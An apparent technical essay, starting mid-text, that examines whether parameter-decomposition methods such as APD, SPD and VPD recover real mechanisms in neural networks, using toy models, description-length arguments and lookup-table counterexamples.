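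The table also supports the researcher's reply on LessWrong. The gap between the two splits is 2p(1 − p), which is largest at p = 0.5 and has the same size at 0.99 as at 0.01. Minimality requires mechanisms to be idle some of the time, not rarely used. The deception circuit in the reader's example would not become invisible merely by being active on half of all tokens. At p = 0.99, however, the better split lowers the count by only 1%, which imperfect training could easily miss. There is no gap in the exception the researcher mentioned, where the two coordinates are always nonzero together, because both splits then need 2p parts.

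### What a ReLU adds

The defence's best reply is that most networks are not linear. For example, adding a ReLU after the identity matrix makes the network compute ReLU(a₁) and ReLU(a₂). In this example, the two inputs are independent, symmetric around zero and never exactly zero. Two independent Gaussian variables whose joint distribution looks the same from every angle meet these conditions (they equal zero with probability zero). These are among the dense inputs that produced a tie without the ReLU.

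In the axis split, the outputs are ReLU(m₁a₁) and ReLU(m₂a₂). If a₁ is positive, m₁ must be 1 to preserve the output. If a₁ is negative, the output is zero for any mask, so the first part has importance 0. The same holds for a₂ and the second part. Each part is needed half the time, so the average number of parts needed is 1.

For the 45-degree split, write s = (a₁ + a₂)/2 and d = (a₁ − a₂)/2. Before the ReLU, the masked outputs are

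(m₁s + m₂d, m₁s − m₂d)

If at least one true output is positive, it contains a contribution from s and one from d. Shrinking either part would change it, so both parts must stay whole. If a₁ and a₂ are both negative, s is negative and larger in size than d. Keeping the first part whole then holds both outputs below zero, whatever the mask of the second. But if both masks were free, m₁ could be 0 while m₂ was 1, and one output would become positive. So exactly one part is needed. Counting importance as 0 or 1 gives these totals:

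| Signs of a₁ and a₂ | Probability | Parts needed, axis split | Parts needed, 45-degree split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both positive | 1/4 | 2 | 2 |
| One positive, one negative | 1/2 | 1 | 2 |
| Both negative | 1/4 | 0 | 1 |
| Average | | 1 | 1.75 |

The same reasoning gives 1.75 for every other rotation that does not bring the axes back onto themselves. Fractional importances narrow the gap slightly, because when both inputs are negative, the first part can shrink as long as m₁ stays at or above |d|/|s|. For Gaussian inputs, this lowers the average from 1.75 to about 1.61, still well above 1.

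The gap widens with more dimensions. With ten coordinates, the axis split needs five parts on average. A rotated split in which every part writes to every coordinate needs all ten whenever any output is positive, which happens on 1,023 of 1,024 inputs.

The inputs here are dense and have no preferred direction, so the ReLU alone selects the axes. Half of the outputs are now zero, so a sceptic can rightly say that there is still a sparse code, and the derivation of Uz requires it. But these zeros come from the network's own nonlinearity, and an autoencoder trained on the inputs would have found no sparse code in them. Minimality also gives the correct answer here with half of the parts in use, which few people would call sparse.

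However, the ReLU distinguishes between the splits only because its input is sometimes negative. If a large bias kept both inputs positive, the network would again be linear on the data and the tie would return. Many language models also use smoother functions. The model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed uses GELU, which has a minimum of about −0.17 and approaches zero only for strongly negative inputs. Shrinking a part that contributes to a moderately negative input therefore changes the output a little, which makes the choice between splits less clear.

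Some weight matrices have no nonlinearity directly after them. In an attention sublayer, one matrix reads the information to copy from each token and another writes it to the destination, with only a weighted average over tokens between them. How the method splits these matrices depends on the data and on nonlinearities elsewhere in the network.

The more serious limit is that the axis parts in this example are the network's neurons. Braun and colleagues regard a neuron-by-neuron description as accurate but needlessly long, and they set out to find a better one. When mechanisms share neurons, as in the pentagon network and the other toy models of superposition, the correct parts are not aligned with the neurons, and the inputs in those models are sparse. The ReLU example therefore refutes the claim that sparse inputs are always what selects the parts, but it doesn't show that a nonlinearity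 alone could separate mechanisms in superposition.

### Addition, zero and rank

Parameter decomposition also relies on assumptions unrelated to how many parts are active. Several resemble those dictionary learning makes about features.

The first assumption is that mechanisms combine by addition, which Braun and colleagues call parameter linearity. It held approximately in their toy models, and the theoretical constructions for computing in superposition satisfy it up to some noise. They say that whether it holds for larger networks is an empirical question.

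Adding two components' weights is not the same as adding their outputs. Suppose a network multiplies its input by one weight and then by another, and each of two components contributes 1 to both weights. Each component alone multiplies the input by 1 × 1 = 1, but together they multiply it by (1 + 1)(1 + 1) = 4. Half of that result comes from multiplying each component's first weight by the other's second, so it belongs to neither component alone.

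Interactions between subcomponents also make up much of what attention does. The attention score between two tokens is a product of a query and a key, so it expands into a sum over pairs of query and key subcomponents. In the second layer of their language model, Bushnaq and colleagues found 15 query subcomponents and 48 key subcomponents in use, which makes 720 possible pairs. A decomposition with few components can therefore still leave many interactions to explain.

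Ablation also assumes that zero is the right baseline, but setting a component to zero can do more than remove the information it carries. A subcomponent that writes roughly 5u on every input works like a bias. Later layers may depend on it, so setting it to zero can ruin the output, and its importance will then be 1 on every input. Replacing its output with the average value would change almost nothing, so whether the subcomponent counts as important depends on the baseline.

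Bushnaq and colleagues describe a subcomponent of the last layer's attention output that seems to play such a role. They examined it while the model was predicting a closing angle bracket with a probability of 0.547. Ablating the other attention-output subcomponents they had traced in that layer lowered the probability only to 0.498, while ablating this one essentially destroyed the prediction. They liken it to a bias. They think it probably matters because it helps set the typical size of the activations, not because it performs a sophisticated computation, but counts of important subcomponents still include parts like it.

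The remaining assumption is that low rank means simple, but a matrix's rank can differ greatly from how hard the matrix is to describe. A 768-by-768 identity matrix has rank 768, yet "return the input unchanged" describes it fully. A rank-one matrix of the same size may take more than 1,500 arbitrary numbers to describe. Rotating a vector by the same angle in each of 384 planes also takes full rank, although the rule is short once one knows the planes. SPD and VPD would penalize up to 768 subcomponents for the identity or the rotation, but only one for the rank-one matrix. A mechanism that is simple in some way other than rank can thus look complicated, and the importance penalty then discourages its use, however faithfully it describes the network.

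## Sparsity as a preference for short explanations

In the two cases so far, parameter sparsity is a claim about networks that could be false. It could instead be a standard for choosing among accurate descriptions of a network, in which case it would not need proof. If two descriptions are equally accurate, we should prefer the shorter one, and a description that mentions only a few parts is short.

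Sharkey leaned towards this view in *Lee Sharkey on Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition*, when Filan asked him whether APD relies on a true decomposition or just finds the nicest one available. Sharkey imagined designing a small network himself and then hearing an equivalent description with more components, or more complex ones. He would accept it as an explanation, but a worse one than his own. Perhaps, then, even a network that someone designed has better and worse explanations but no true one.

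### Length in bits

The minimum description length principle makes this preference precise. A description's length is the number of bits needed to send it, and the principle is to choose the shortest description that is accurate enough. Naming one of N equally likely items takes log₂N bits, so naming one of 100 components takes about 6.6 bits.

Braun and colleagues derive APD's criteria from this principle. Suppose a network has C components and we use α bits to report each one's attribution on an input. Reporting all of them takes Cα bits. If most attributions are zero, it is shorter to list only the active components, even though each then takes α + log₂C bits, where the extra log₂C bits identify the component.

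So far, each component has rank one. Two rank-one pieces that are always active together cost 2α + 2log₂C bits as separate components, but only 2α + log₂C as a single component of rank two, which needs only one name. In general, the description length for an input x is

L(x) = Σ (log₂C + α · rank(P_c)), summed over the active components

where the rank is the total over all the component's matrices. The first term grows with the number of active components, which gives the minimality criterion. The second grows with their rank, which gives simplicity. Faithfulness does not come from counting bits. It specifies which network the description is about, so Braun and colleagues add it as a separate loss.

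The value of α determines when two pieces should merge. Suppose each piece is active equally often, and whenever one is active, the other is too with probability q. Comparing the average costs shows that merging them gives a shorter description if

q > 2α / (2α + log₂C)

With 100 components, this threshold is 0.23 for α = 1, 0.68 for α = 7 and 0.97 for α = 100. At α = 0, all the components merge into the whole network. Braun and colleagues describe α as controlling the decomposition's resolution. The clustering step in VPD has a similar setting, which Bushnaq and colleagues say they did not tune carefully. So someone has to choose α before the principle can determine the number of parts.

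### One component or 50 neurons

One of Braun and colleagues' toy networks computes 100 functions with 50 neurons, and each input uses one function on average. Each neuron has a row of weights in one matrix and a column in another, which makes two rank-one pieces. The ideal component for a function also has rank one in each matrix. The table compares several descriptions, with α = 7.

| Description | Calculation | Bits per input |
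|---|---|---|
| One active component out of 100 | 6.6 + 2 × 7 | 20.6 |
| Ten active components out of 100 | 10 × 20.6 | 206 |
| All 50 neurons | 50 × 2 × 7 | 700 |
| Only the active neurons, if there are 25 | 25 × (5.6 + 2 × 7) | 491 |
| The whole network as one component | 100 × 7 | 700 |

The list of all 50 neurons needs no names because it never changes. It is accurate, but 34 times as long as the description with one component. With this coding scheme, the components give a shorter description when 33 or fewer are active at once.

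The receiver also needs the components themselves, and the table leaves out the bits required to send them. The layers on either side of the neurons are 1,000 wide, so each component takes 2 × (1,000 + 50) = 2,100 numbers. All 100 take 210,000, compared with 100,000 for the neurons' weights. At 7 bits per number, sending the components takes an extra 770,000 bits, but using them saves about 679 bits on every input, so the total message is shorter after about 1,130 inputs.

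This one-off cost is negligible for a large dataset unless the number of components grows with the data, as it does in Bushnaq and colleagues' lookup table, which has one component per training example. With a million examples, each input needs only one component, and naming it takes 20 bits. If that component has a total rank of two, L(x) is about 34 bits, however many mechanisms the network really uses. L(x) covers only the cost per input, so it cannot rule out the lookup table. The ablation requirement does rule it out, but it constrains the network's behavior rather than the length of the description.

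### The same principle applied to activations

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, had already used description length to judge sparse autoencoders. Their message consists of a dictionary, sent once, and a sparse code for each activation. If a code has L0 active latents out of D, with B bits for each coefficient, its length is at most about

L0 × (B + log₂D)

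This count has the same form as Braun and colleagues' count for rank-one components. For an autoencoder on GPT-2 with 65 of 25,000 latents active and B = 7, it gives 1,405 bits per token. Sending the 768 entries of the activation directly would take 5,376 bits, but this comparison favors the autoencoder because it explains only 93% of the variance.

The sparsest dictionary they consider has a separate latent for every possible sequence of 128 tokens. They report 13,993 bits for it, but they got this by multiplying B by log₂D, while their formula adds them. The formula gives 7 + 1,999 = 2,006 bits, which is still longer than the ordinary autoencoder's code but shorter than the raw activation.

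Minimizing description length can avoid some of the faults that a sparsity penalty causes. Suppose two independent features are each present on 10% of inputs. Adding a third latent for inputs that contain both lowers the average L0 from 0.20 to 0.19, but it raises the description length from 0.938 to 0.954 bits, so minimizing description length keeps the features separate.

Ayonrinde and colleagues also compared autoencoders with equal reconstruction error on images of handwritten digits. Those with many active latents learned small fragments, and those with very few learned something close to whole digits. The shortest descriptions came from autoencoders between these extremes, which learned pen strokes that several digits share.

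But a short code does not always separate features. In Leask and colleagues' example of three colours and three shapes, suppose all nine combinations are equally common. With B = 7, six separate latents need 2 × (7 + log₂6) = 19.2 bits, while nine compounds such as "blue square" need 7 + log₂9 = 10.2 bits. Dropping the coefficients, which never vary here, only makes the two lengths equal, because naming one of three colours and one of three shapes takes as many bits as naming one of nine combinations. The separate latents then give a shorter total description only because their dictionary is smaller, and Ayonrinde and colleagues treat the bits needed to describe the dictionary as negligible for large datasets.

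The principle also applies to groups of directions. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) compares ordinary sparse autoencoders with block-sparse ones, which activate whole groups of directions together. With four directions per block, naming 5 active blocks out of 1,000 takes about 43 bits, while naming the same 20 directions individually out of 4,000 takes about 178. In that comparison, descriptions were shortest with blocks of two to four directions. As in APD, the saving comes from giving pieces that work together a single name.

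Minimum description length ranks descriptions of the same thing, so it gives no reason to describe weights rather than activations. Braun and colleagues say that sparse autoencoders compress activations, while APD compresses the causal processes that the network applies to them. Anyone who prefers the second needs another reason, such as wanting to understand the computation and not just its results.

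### The proxy problem

A short description of the weights in use may not be a short description of the computation. Bushnaq and colleagues concede that describing the weights is "merely a proxy" for describing the computation. They want to explain how a network transforms its inputs, including what happens at its nonlinearities, but a list of active subcomponents leaves that out. They also say the field lacks a principled, general measure of how simple a subcomponent's computation is.

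The proxy fails in one of their examples, a toy network with 64 rank-one circuits in layers of 21 neurons, where only one circuit is active at a time. The circuits come in groups of eight that share neurons, so the eight matrices in a group add up to a matrix that is still rank one. Naming one of the eight groups takes 3 bits, while naming one of the 64 circuits takes 6. The bit count is therefore lower for eight mixed components, although explaining each one in words would mean describing eight different jobs.

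Bushnaq and colleagues want the 64 separate circuits, and VPD's penalty on frequent use pushes the decomposition towards them. But an efficient code gives a longer name to a component that is active on one input in 64 than to one that is active on one input in eight, whereas VPD's penalty per use is lower for the rarer component. So the researchers' idea of a simple part comes partly from description length and partly from their view of what counts as a single mechanism.

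Interactions between components cause a similar problem. Ayonrinde and colleagues argue that a short explanation is interpretable only if people can understand its features separately. Ten active components form 45 pairs, and a nonlinearity can make one component's effect depend on another component. Bushnaq and colleagues report early measurements suggesting that interactions between subcomponents may be simpler than the worst case. They speculate that if many subcomponents interacted, it would be hard to ablate many of them safely, but call the evidence far from definitive.

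### New inputs and edits

A short description is more useful if it also works on inputs it was not made for. Bushnaq and colleagues looked for the subcomponents their language model needs to predict "her" after "The princess lost". The full model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. When they set each subcomponent's mask to its importance, six subcomponents were enough to raise the probability to 0.895. But when they searched for the most damaging partial ablations of the other subcomponents, it fell below 0.0005.

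A search that accounted for such ablations kept 150 subcomponents, and the probability under the same kind of attack was 0.443. With about 10,000 subcomponents in use across the model, naming six takes about 80 bits and naming 150 takes about 2,000, ignoring token positions.

The six subcomponents on the short list also predicted "her" after "The lady lost", with a probability of 0.895. Bushnaq and colleagues explain that these subcomponents promote "her" but fail to suppress other pathways that would predict different words. The six are therefore a reasonable summary of what favours the prediction, but a poor guide to what would happen if other parts of the model changed. Which list is better depends on its use, including how much robustness is needed.

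A description of the mechanism has to stay accurate on other inputs or under interventions, and whether it does is a fact about the network. If a description only had to reproduce the most likely next word on this prompt, the single word "her" would be enough, and it is shorter than either list.

Editing is a demanding test because it changes the network's real weights. In the lookup table, editing the component for one example would add an essentially arbitrary vector to those weights, which could change the network's output on any input. The emoticon edit did better than that, but LoRA, which needs no description of the network's mechanisms, did better still with enough training examples. An edit can therefore show that a description is useful, even though edits can also succeed without one.

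### What the preference still assumes

Braun and colleagues think it reasonable to *define* a network's mechanisms as the components that minimise the description length of its behaviour, averaged over the training data. This avoids having to prove that the shortest description matches some independent list of true mechanisms. Bushnaq and colleagues call components that meet all their criteria strong candidates for the real mechanisms, but only if one first accepts that such mechanisms exist outside toy models.

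The definition does not guarantee that the shortest description is much shorter than the alternatives. Most objects cannot be compressed. Fewer than one in 1,000 strings of a given length have a description more than ten bits shorter than the string itself, because there are too few short descriptions. A large saving is therefore evidence of structure, but that structure may not be in the network. The random matrices in the previous section showed that sparse inputs can make the weights look sparsely used even if the network has learned nothing from training.

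Ayonrinde and colleagues also do more than prefer short explanations. They hypothesise that their codes are short because the true features are sparse, though they do not guarantee that an autoencoder's latents are the true features. Braun and colleagues' derivation likewise starts from their suspicion that many models use their weights selectively. Without that suspicion, there would be little reason to expect a sparse code to be the shortest.

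The preference for short descriptions is easier to defend if the level of detail can vary. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest replacing fixed importances with cut-offs that trade accuracy against length. A single decomposition could then give both a short description, with only the most influential subcomponents, and longer ones that reproduce the model more closely. This removes the need for one correct number of active parts, but how quickly accuracy improves with length still depends on the network.

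A preference for short explanations can also favor neurons over components. If the toy network needed 60 of its 100 components on every input, reporting their attributions alone would take 60 × 14 = 840 bits. Listing all 50 neurons takes 700 bits, so it would be the better description.

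## What the toy models show

Toy networks are small enough that researchers can say in advance what a correct decomposition would look like. Braun and colleagues tested APD on four kinds of toy network. Bushnaq and colleagues repeated three of these tests with SPD and added harder ones. Both methods mostly found the parts the researchers expected. How strongly this supports parameter sparsity depends on where the expected answers came from, and on whether the same method would have found sparse parts in any network given the same inputs.

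### Recovering the columns of a matrix

The pentagon network computes ReLU(WᵀWx + b), where W compresses five features into two dimensions. Each feature is present in 5% of inputs, with a strength between 0 and 1. A larger version compresses 40 features into 10 dimensions.

Braun and colleagues treat the one-column matrices described earlier as the correct parts of W. Each is enough when only its own feature is present. Singular value decomposition, the standard way to split a matrix, could not find them because it splits a rank-two matrix into at most two parts.

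For each column of W, both teams found the learned part whose corresponding column was closest in direction, then compared the two columns. They report the average cosine similarity and the average ratio of lengths, both of which would be 1 for a perfect match.

| Network | Method | Cosine similarity | Length ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 features in 2 dimensions | APD | 0.998 | 0.893 |
| 5 features in 2 dimensions | SPD | 1.000 | 0.993 |
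| 40 features in 10 dimensions | APD | 0.996 | 0.935 |
| 40 features in 10 dimensions | SPD | 1.000 | 1.010 |

A cosine of 0.998 corresponds to an angle of less than 4 degrees, so APD found the directions almost exactly. But its columns were 11% too short in the small network and 6.5% too short in the large one. Because APD's components sum to W, the missing length has to be in other components. Braun and colleagues suspect that the penalty on rank conflicts with reconstructing the output, and that each component picks up small amounts of the other mechanisms to reproduce interference between features. SPD, which has no rank penalty, shows almost no shrinkage.

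These two scores don't measure whether the parts are separate. A single component equal to W would score 1 on both, since each of its columns matches perfectly. For APD, whose components can have any rank, the evidence of separation is a plot showing that each component holds one column in the small network. SPD's scores are stronger evidence because its subcomponents are rank-one matrices, whose columns are all parallel. No two of the pentagon's directions are parallel, so matching all five takes at least five subcomponents. SPD kept exactly five of the 20 it started with.

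APD was also hard to train on the small network. Braun and colleagues had to compute attributions from the decomposed model instead of the target model, a change that did not help in other settings. SPD needed less tuning and gave the same result with different random seeds.

In the larger network, inputs contained two features on average, and about 60% contained at least two. Braun and colleagues nevertheless set k, the number of components that APD keeps active, to 1, and APD still found the right directions. This is possible because many of the features are weak, so leaving them out does little harm. A successful run with k = 1 is therefore not evidence that the network needs only one component per input.

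Because the inputs are sums of a few perpendicular directions, the columns would be an equally sparse split of W even if W's entries were random. Success here shows that the training procedure can find a sparse split with more parts than the rank of W, but not that the network learned to use its weights sparsely.

### A sparse code through a densely used matrix

Bushnaq and colleagues made the test harder by inserting an identity matrix I between W and Wᵀ, so that the network computes ReLU(WᵀIWx + b). The activations on both sides of I are the same sparse sums of directions as before. A sparse autoencoder trained on either side should therefore look for the same five directions. SPD again found five subcomponents for W, but only two for I, although 20 were available. In the larger network it found 40 for W and 10 for I. APD did not find the expected parts.

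An alternative split of I would follow the sparse code. If w₁, …, w₅ are the pentagon's directions, each of length one, then

I = ⅖(w₁w₁ᵀ + w₂w₂ᵀ + w₃w₃ᵀ + w₄w₄ᵀ + w₅w₅ᵀ)

This gives one part for each feature, and the parts add up to I. Suppose only feature 1 is present, at strength 1. The five parts contribute 0.40, 0.04, 0.26, 0.26 and 0.04 to the reading for feature 1. Keeping only feature 1's own part would reduce the reading from 1 to 0.4, so all five parts must be kept in full. A split along two perpendicular axes needs at most two parts. SPD's penalty is therefore lower for the two axes, even though each activation has a sparse code in terms of the five directions.

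The matrix I acts like the layer in the first section that passes the pentagon's activation on unchanged. No two of the pentagon's directions are perpendicular, so at least four of the five features need both parts of I. In 77% of inputs no feature is present, so the activation is zero and neither part is needed. An input therefore needs an average of between 0.41 and 0.45 parts out of two, which looks fairly sparse only because most inputs are empty.

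The contrast is clearer in the larger network, because only 13% of its inputs are empty. Bushnaq and colleagues expect almost all the subcomponents of I to matter on every input, but they don't report a measured count. If all ten matter whenever a feature is present, an average of 8.7 matter per input. For W, the average is about two of 40 subcomponents, if the column for every feature present matters.

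This is the best evidence from the toy models that parameter sparsity is different from activation sparsity. The code is sparse throughout, but the model uses the first matrix sparsely and the identity matrix after it densely, and SPD's subcomponents reflect this difference. The result also shows that SPD does not split a matrix merely because it has spare subcomponents. However, the researchers inserted the identity matrix themselves, and it has no nonlinearity of its own that could complicate the result.

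### A hundred functions and 50 neurons

In the pentagon network, superposition mostly concerns storage. The network with 100 functions and 50 neurons from the previous section tests computation, and Braun and colleagues call what it does compressed computation. Each of its 100 inputs is nonzero 1% of the time, with a value between −1 and 1, and the network must output x + ReLU(x) for each. A fixed random matrix maps each input to a direction in a 1,000-dimensional space, and its transpose reads the outputs from that space. An MLP sublayer with 50 neurons sits between the two matrices, with a residual connection that adds the sublayer's input to its output. The residual connection supplies the x, so the sublayer is meant to compute the 100 ReLUs.

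Braun and colleagues started APD with 130 components because some stop being active during training. They found a component for each of the 100 functions, and each used much the same neurons as the target network did for that function. They then set a single input to 1 and repeatedly deleted a random half of the components. The output changed a great deal when the component for that input was among those deleted, and hardly changed otherwise.

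The separation was imperfect because some components also computed part of a second function. Deleting such a component increased the error when its second input was present, so the errors after these deletions fell into two clusters on the training data. In a two-layer version, with 25 neurons in each layer and 200 starting components, more of the components handled two functions.

SPD gave a cleaner result for the sublayer's first matrix, W_in, splitting it into 100 subcomponents, one for each input. It split the second matrix, W_out, into 50 subcomponents, whereas APD had split it into about 100 parts, one for each function. Bushnaq and colleagues found that the 50 subcomponents were active together even when only one input was present, and interpreted them as a single mechanism of rank 50 that passes on the neurons' outputs.

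So within one small sublayer, an input uses about 1% of the parts of one matrix and all the parts of the other. The densely used matrix, like the identity matrix, has no nonlinearity directly after it. This result is stronger evidence than the identity matrix because training produced W_out. But it also shows that the "known" answers were uncertain. Bushnaq and colleagues say they were originally unsure whether W_out contained 100 mechanisms or one, and settled the question with SPD. They attribute APD's answer to a poor choice of k.

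SPD's result also depended on the importance penalty β₃. When β₃ was small, one input activated many subcomponents of W_in, while a large β₃ split W_out into roughly one subcomponent per input, which resembles APD's result. With the large penalty, the importances fell well below 1 and the reconstruction error rose. The researchers therefore had a reason to reject that decomposition and prefer 50 parts without knowing the answer, although this evidence came from SPD's own losses.

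The count of 100 for W_in is weaker evidence than it looks, because SPD had exactly 100 subcomponents for each matrix in that experiment. The count of 50 for W_out was not limited by this. SPD had more room in the larger experiments, where it started with 400 subcomponents for a two-layer network and 500 for a three-layer network that computes 102 functions with 51 neurons. It again found one group of W_in subcomponents for each function, now spread over the layers, and one large block for the W_out matrices. APD struggled with more than two layers, while SPD succeeded, but SPD's results varied with the random seed.

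### What the compressed-computation network computes

The argument that this network had 100 mechanisms in 50 neurons was based on its error. For a value drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, the square of ReLU(x) averages 1/6. A network that used one neuron for each of 50 functions and ignored the other 50 would therefore have an average error of 1/12 (about 0.083) per function, measured only when the function's input is present. The trained network's error was about 0.06. It also treated all 100 inputs alike, so it seemed to be sharing neurons to compute every function.

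In *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (2025), Bhagat, Molas Medina and colleagues gave a different explanation. One of them, Stefan Heimersheim, had also worked on APD. They noticed that the residual connection does not return the inputs exactly. The 100 random directions are not quite perpendicular, and in 1,000 dimensions two of them typically have a cosine of about 0.03 in size. Each output therefore receives a little of every other input, which the sublayer has to correct. Its real task is

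ReLU(x) + Mx

where the mixing matrix M contains these unwanted overlaps with the sign reversed.

Bhagat and colleagues removed the residual connection and added M directly to the correct answers so they could vary its size. With M set to zero, the trained network no longer did better than computing half the functions and ignoring the rest. As they increased M from zero, the error fell almost linearly, then rose again at large values. Random matrices of a suitable size worked much like the original overlaps.

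Braun and colleagues had supposed that the residual connection only helped training find a good solution. To test this, Bhagat and colleagues trained a network with M and then continued training it without M. Its error immediately rose to at least that of the simple strategy. They also found that the neurons mostly read and write within the 50-dimensional subspace where M has positive eigenvalues, the directions that M scales without reversing. A network whose weights they calculated from M, without training, also beat the simple strategy. They have not fully worked out how the trained network operates, but its advantage clearly depends on M.

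The decompositions can still be right about which weights matter on each input, but the 100 subcomponents of W_in are no longer good evidence that SPD found 100 ReLU computations sharing neurons. The 100 input directions are linearly independent, so any W_in can be split into one rank-one part for each of them, and with 1% of inputs present, about one part is needed at a time. A network that had learned only to correct the overlaps could give the same result. SPD may be recovering only the list of inputs in W_in, which would leave open what the neurons do with them.

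Bushnaq and colleagues cite Bhagat and colleagues on how the network may be doing its task, but keep the task in their tests. One commenter on the post argued that this setup was unlikely to produce computation in superposition. Sharing neurons lets a network do many things with low precision, while the usual squared error favours doing a few things exactly. The commenter suggested using discrete answers, several steps of computation, or a loss that punishes large errors more instead.

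The choice of loss can determine whether a network concentrates its error in some outputs or spreads it across all of them. Suppose a network can either get half of its outputs exactly right and miss the rest by 1, or miss all of them by 0.75. The average squared error is 0.5 for the first option and 0.56 for the second, so training on squared error favours the first. The average fourth power of the error is 0.5 for the first and 0.32 for the second, so training on that favours the second. Later experiments support this, since networks without the residual connection that are trained on the fourth power of the error compute all 100 functions about equally well, using five to seven neurons for each. Such a network is a better test for parameter decomposition than the original.

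*Compressed Computation* studied another form of neuron sharing, in a network that computes the logical AND of every pair of its sparse inputs with a limited number of neurons. Training produced a dense circuit, unlike the constructions in which most weights are negligible. The experiment did not test APD or SPD, and a dense circuit can still contain sparsely used components.

### A two-step attention circuit

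Christensen and Smith applied SPD to a task with more than one step. Each sequence contains 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 128. A special token s appears once at a random position and again at the end, and the model must predict the token that followed the first s. For example, if the sequence contains "s, 17", the answer is 17. Their model was a transformer with two attention layers, one head in each and no MLP sublayers.

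A model of this kind solves the task with an induction head, a known attention circuit. In the first layer, token 17 attends to the s before it and records that it follows an s. In the second layer, the final s attends to token 17 and copies its identity. SPD's decomposition can therefore be compared with an expected answer that does not come from SPD's own losses. That answer covers where information has to move, but not how many rank-one pieces should move it.

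SPD mostly assigned importance to the expected positions. The first layer's query, key and value matrices each used one subcomponent, as did the second layer's query and key matrices. The second layer's value matrix used 11, with about five active at the position of the answer. Christensen and Smith think it needs more because it has to carry the identity of one of 128 tokens, which a single direction cannot do clearly.

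The first layer's key subcomponent aligns each token with the position that follows it. Removing the position information from the answer token before its query was formed reduced its attention to the earlier s from 1.0 to 0.09. This result is evidence about the computation itself, not just about how many parts were active.

The decomposed model reproduced the predictions very closely, but not all of the attention patterns. Christensen and Smith measured the mismatch with KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are the same. The divergence was 0.002 for the second layer's attention and 0.385 for the first layer's. The mismatch may be harmless, because at most positions the first layer's attention has no effect on the final prediction, and a position with no active query subcomponent attends equally to every token it can see. But the decomposition therefore describes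 only how the model makes this one prediction, not everything the attention layers do.

The sparsity in this experiment is mainly across positions, and the task guarantees much of it, because only the last token's prediction counts and only three of the 64 positions matter to it. Across sequences, most of the circuit is in constant use. Every sequence needs the same five subcomponents outside the second layer's value matrix, and even in that matrix, about five of 11 are active at once. The result is better evidence that the circuit has low rank than that the model has many mechanisms and uses only a few for each input. However, SPD did find a smaller circuit than a baseline that repeatedly removed the least useful singular vectors.

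Christensen and Smith note that the correct answer is hard to establish even for a toy transformer, and that most of their evidence comes from ablations. This is a limitation because SPD's training also uses ablations. The experiment with position information is more independent, since it changes the inputs to one of the model's matrices and leaves the subcomponents intact.

### Answers chosen by the method's own criteria

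For the pentagon network, Braun and colleagues argue that the columns are the correct mechanisms because they sum to W, few are needed on each input, and each has rank one. APD's losses reward these same three properties, called faithfulness, minimality and simplicity. If APD finds the columns, it has therefore found a good solution to its own optimisation problem. That result is informative because APD failed at the same problem with an identity matrix added. But the experiment cannot show that the criteria are the right ones, because a critic who rejects minimality as a guide to mechanisms has no reason to accept the columns as the answer.

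One of Braun and colleagues' experiments mostly avoids the circularity, because they wrote the network's weights by hand and so knew which neurons computed which function. The two-layer network computes four different functions of the same variable x, using ten neurons for each. A separate control bit switches each function on, with probability 0.05.

This network also has a non-sparse input, x, which is always present. The weights that act on x therefore always receive a signal, and a nonlinearity has to stop unselected curves from affecting the output. Splitting those weights by input direction would not separate the curves, so APD has to use the fact that a curve affects the output only when its control bit is on.

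APD got the answer approximately right. Most of the weights in each of the four components belonged to a single curve. However, some weights that were zero in the target were nonzero in the components, and parts of two curves' output weights ended up in the wrong component. Small changes in the settings made training diverge, and Braun and colleagues describe the run they present as cherry-picked. This makes the result the least reliable of the tests, even though this test had the most independent answer. They suspect that a hand-written network may be harder for APD than a trained one, or that the penalty on rank discourages a component from having a few weights alone in a layer.

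The control bits are still rare, so even this experiment depends on sparse use that the researchers built in. A harder test would keep the known mechanisms but make them common. Bhagat and colleagues describe networks that would suit this test. When each input is present at least about 20% of the time, the networks stop spreading functions over many neurons and instead compute about half of the functions with one neuron each, approximating the rest with a roughly constant output.

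Such a network computes 50 functions, and its W_in should split into one part for each neuron. If every input were always present, with positive and negative values equally likely, about 25 of the 50 parts would be in use at once, but minimality should still favour the neurons over a rotated split, as in the two-input ReLU example. If SPD found the neurons under those conditions, rare inputs could not explain its success.

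## Whether the network determines its decomposition

In the toy models, researchers could compare a decomposition with an expected answer. Nobody has such an answer for a language model, so the method's requirements have to pick out the right parts on their own. If many decompositions met those requirements and were equally sparse, the one that training happened to find would reveal little about the network, and decomposing weights instead of activations would have little advantage.

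It is not enough for the parts to add up to the network's weights, as the expert networks with their leftover component show. The main safeguard is mechanistic faithfulness, which requires that on any input, the unimportant parts can be ablated in any combination, partly or fully, without changing the output.

### Lookup tables and cancelling pairs

Bushnaq and colleagues justify this requirement with the lookup table described earlier, which has an invented component θ_x for every training input x:

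f(x; θ_x) = f(x; θ)

The component has importance 1 on x and 0 on every other input. Constructing this component does not require looking inside the target network. As with the expert networks, a leftover component can make the components sum to θ.

Suppose a network multiplies its input by a single weight of 1 and has 1,000 training inputs. The lookup table has one invented component for each input, each with a weight of 1, and a leftover component of −999. If we delete everything except the current input's component, the output is correct. But the requirement also allows us to keep the other 999 invented components and delete only the leftover, which makes the weight 1,000, or to keep the leftover and delete the other 999, which makes it −998. Both weights give the wrong output, so the lookup table fails the requirement on every input.

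The requirement also excludes cancelling pairs. Suppose that on some input, component A adds 5 to an output and component B subtracts 5. With masks m_A and m_B, their joint contribution is

5(m_A − m_B)

Deleting both changes nothing, but deleting just one changes the output by 5, so both components have importance 1.

Whether the pair is idle depends on whether A and B count as one component or two. If they are one component, a single mask m scales both, so their contribution is 5(m − m) = 0 and the component is idle. VPD tests rank-one subcomponents before grouping them, so it applies the stricter standard. Bushnaq and colleagues do not know whether this causes substantial problems in practice.

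The requirement also makes it possible to combine explanations of different inputs. If the components in S₁ explain the output on x₁ and those in S₂ explain it on x₂, then the two sets together should work on both inputs:

f(x₁; S₁ ∪ S₂) ≈ f(x₁; θ) and f(x₂; S₁ ∪ S₂) ≈ f(x₂; θ)

This follows because the components that x₂ adds are inactive on x₁, so keeping them doesn't change the output for x₁. In the lookup table, by contrast, combining the components for two inputs doubles the weight and makes both outputs wrong.

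The language model's decomposition reuses subcomponents across prompts, which a lookup table would not do. It uses 150 subcomponents to predict "her" after "The princess lost" and 160 to predict "his" after "The prince lost". Of these, 95 appear in both sets at the same token position.

### When there is only one answer

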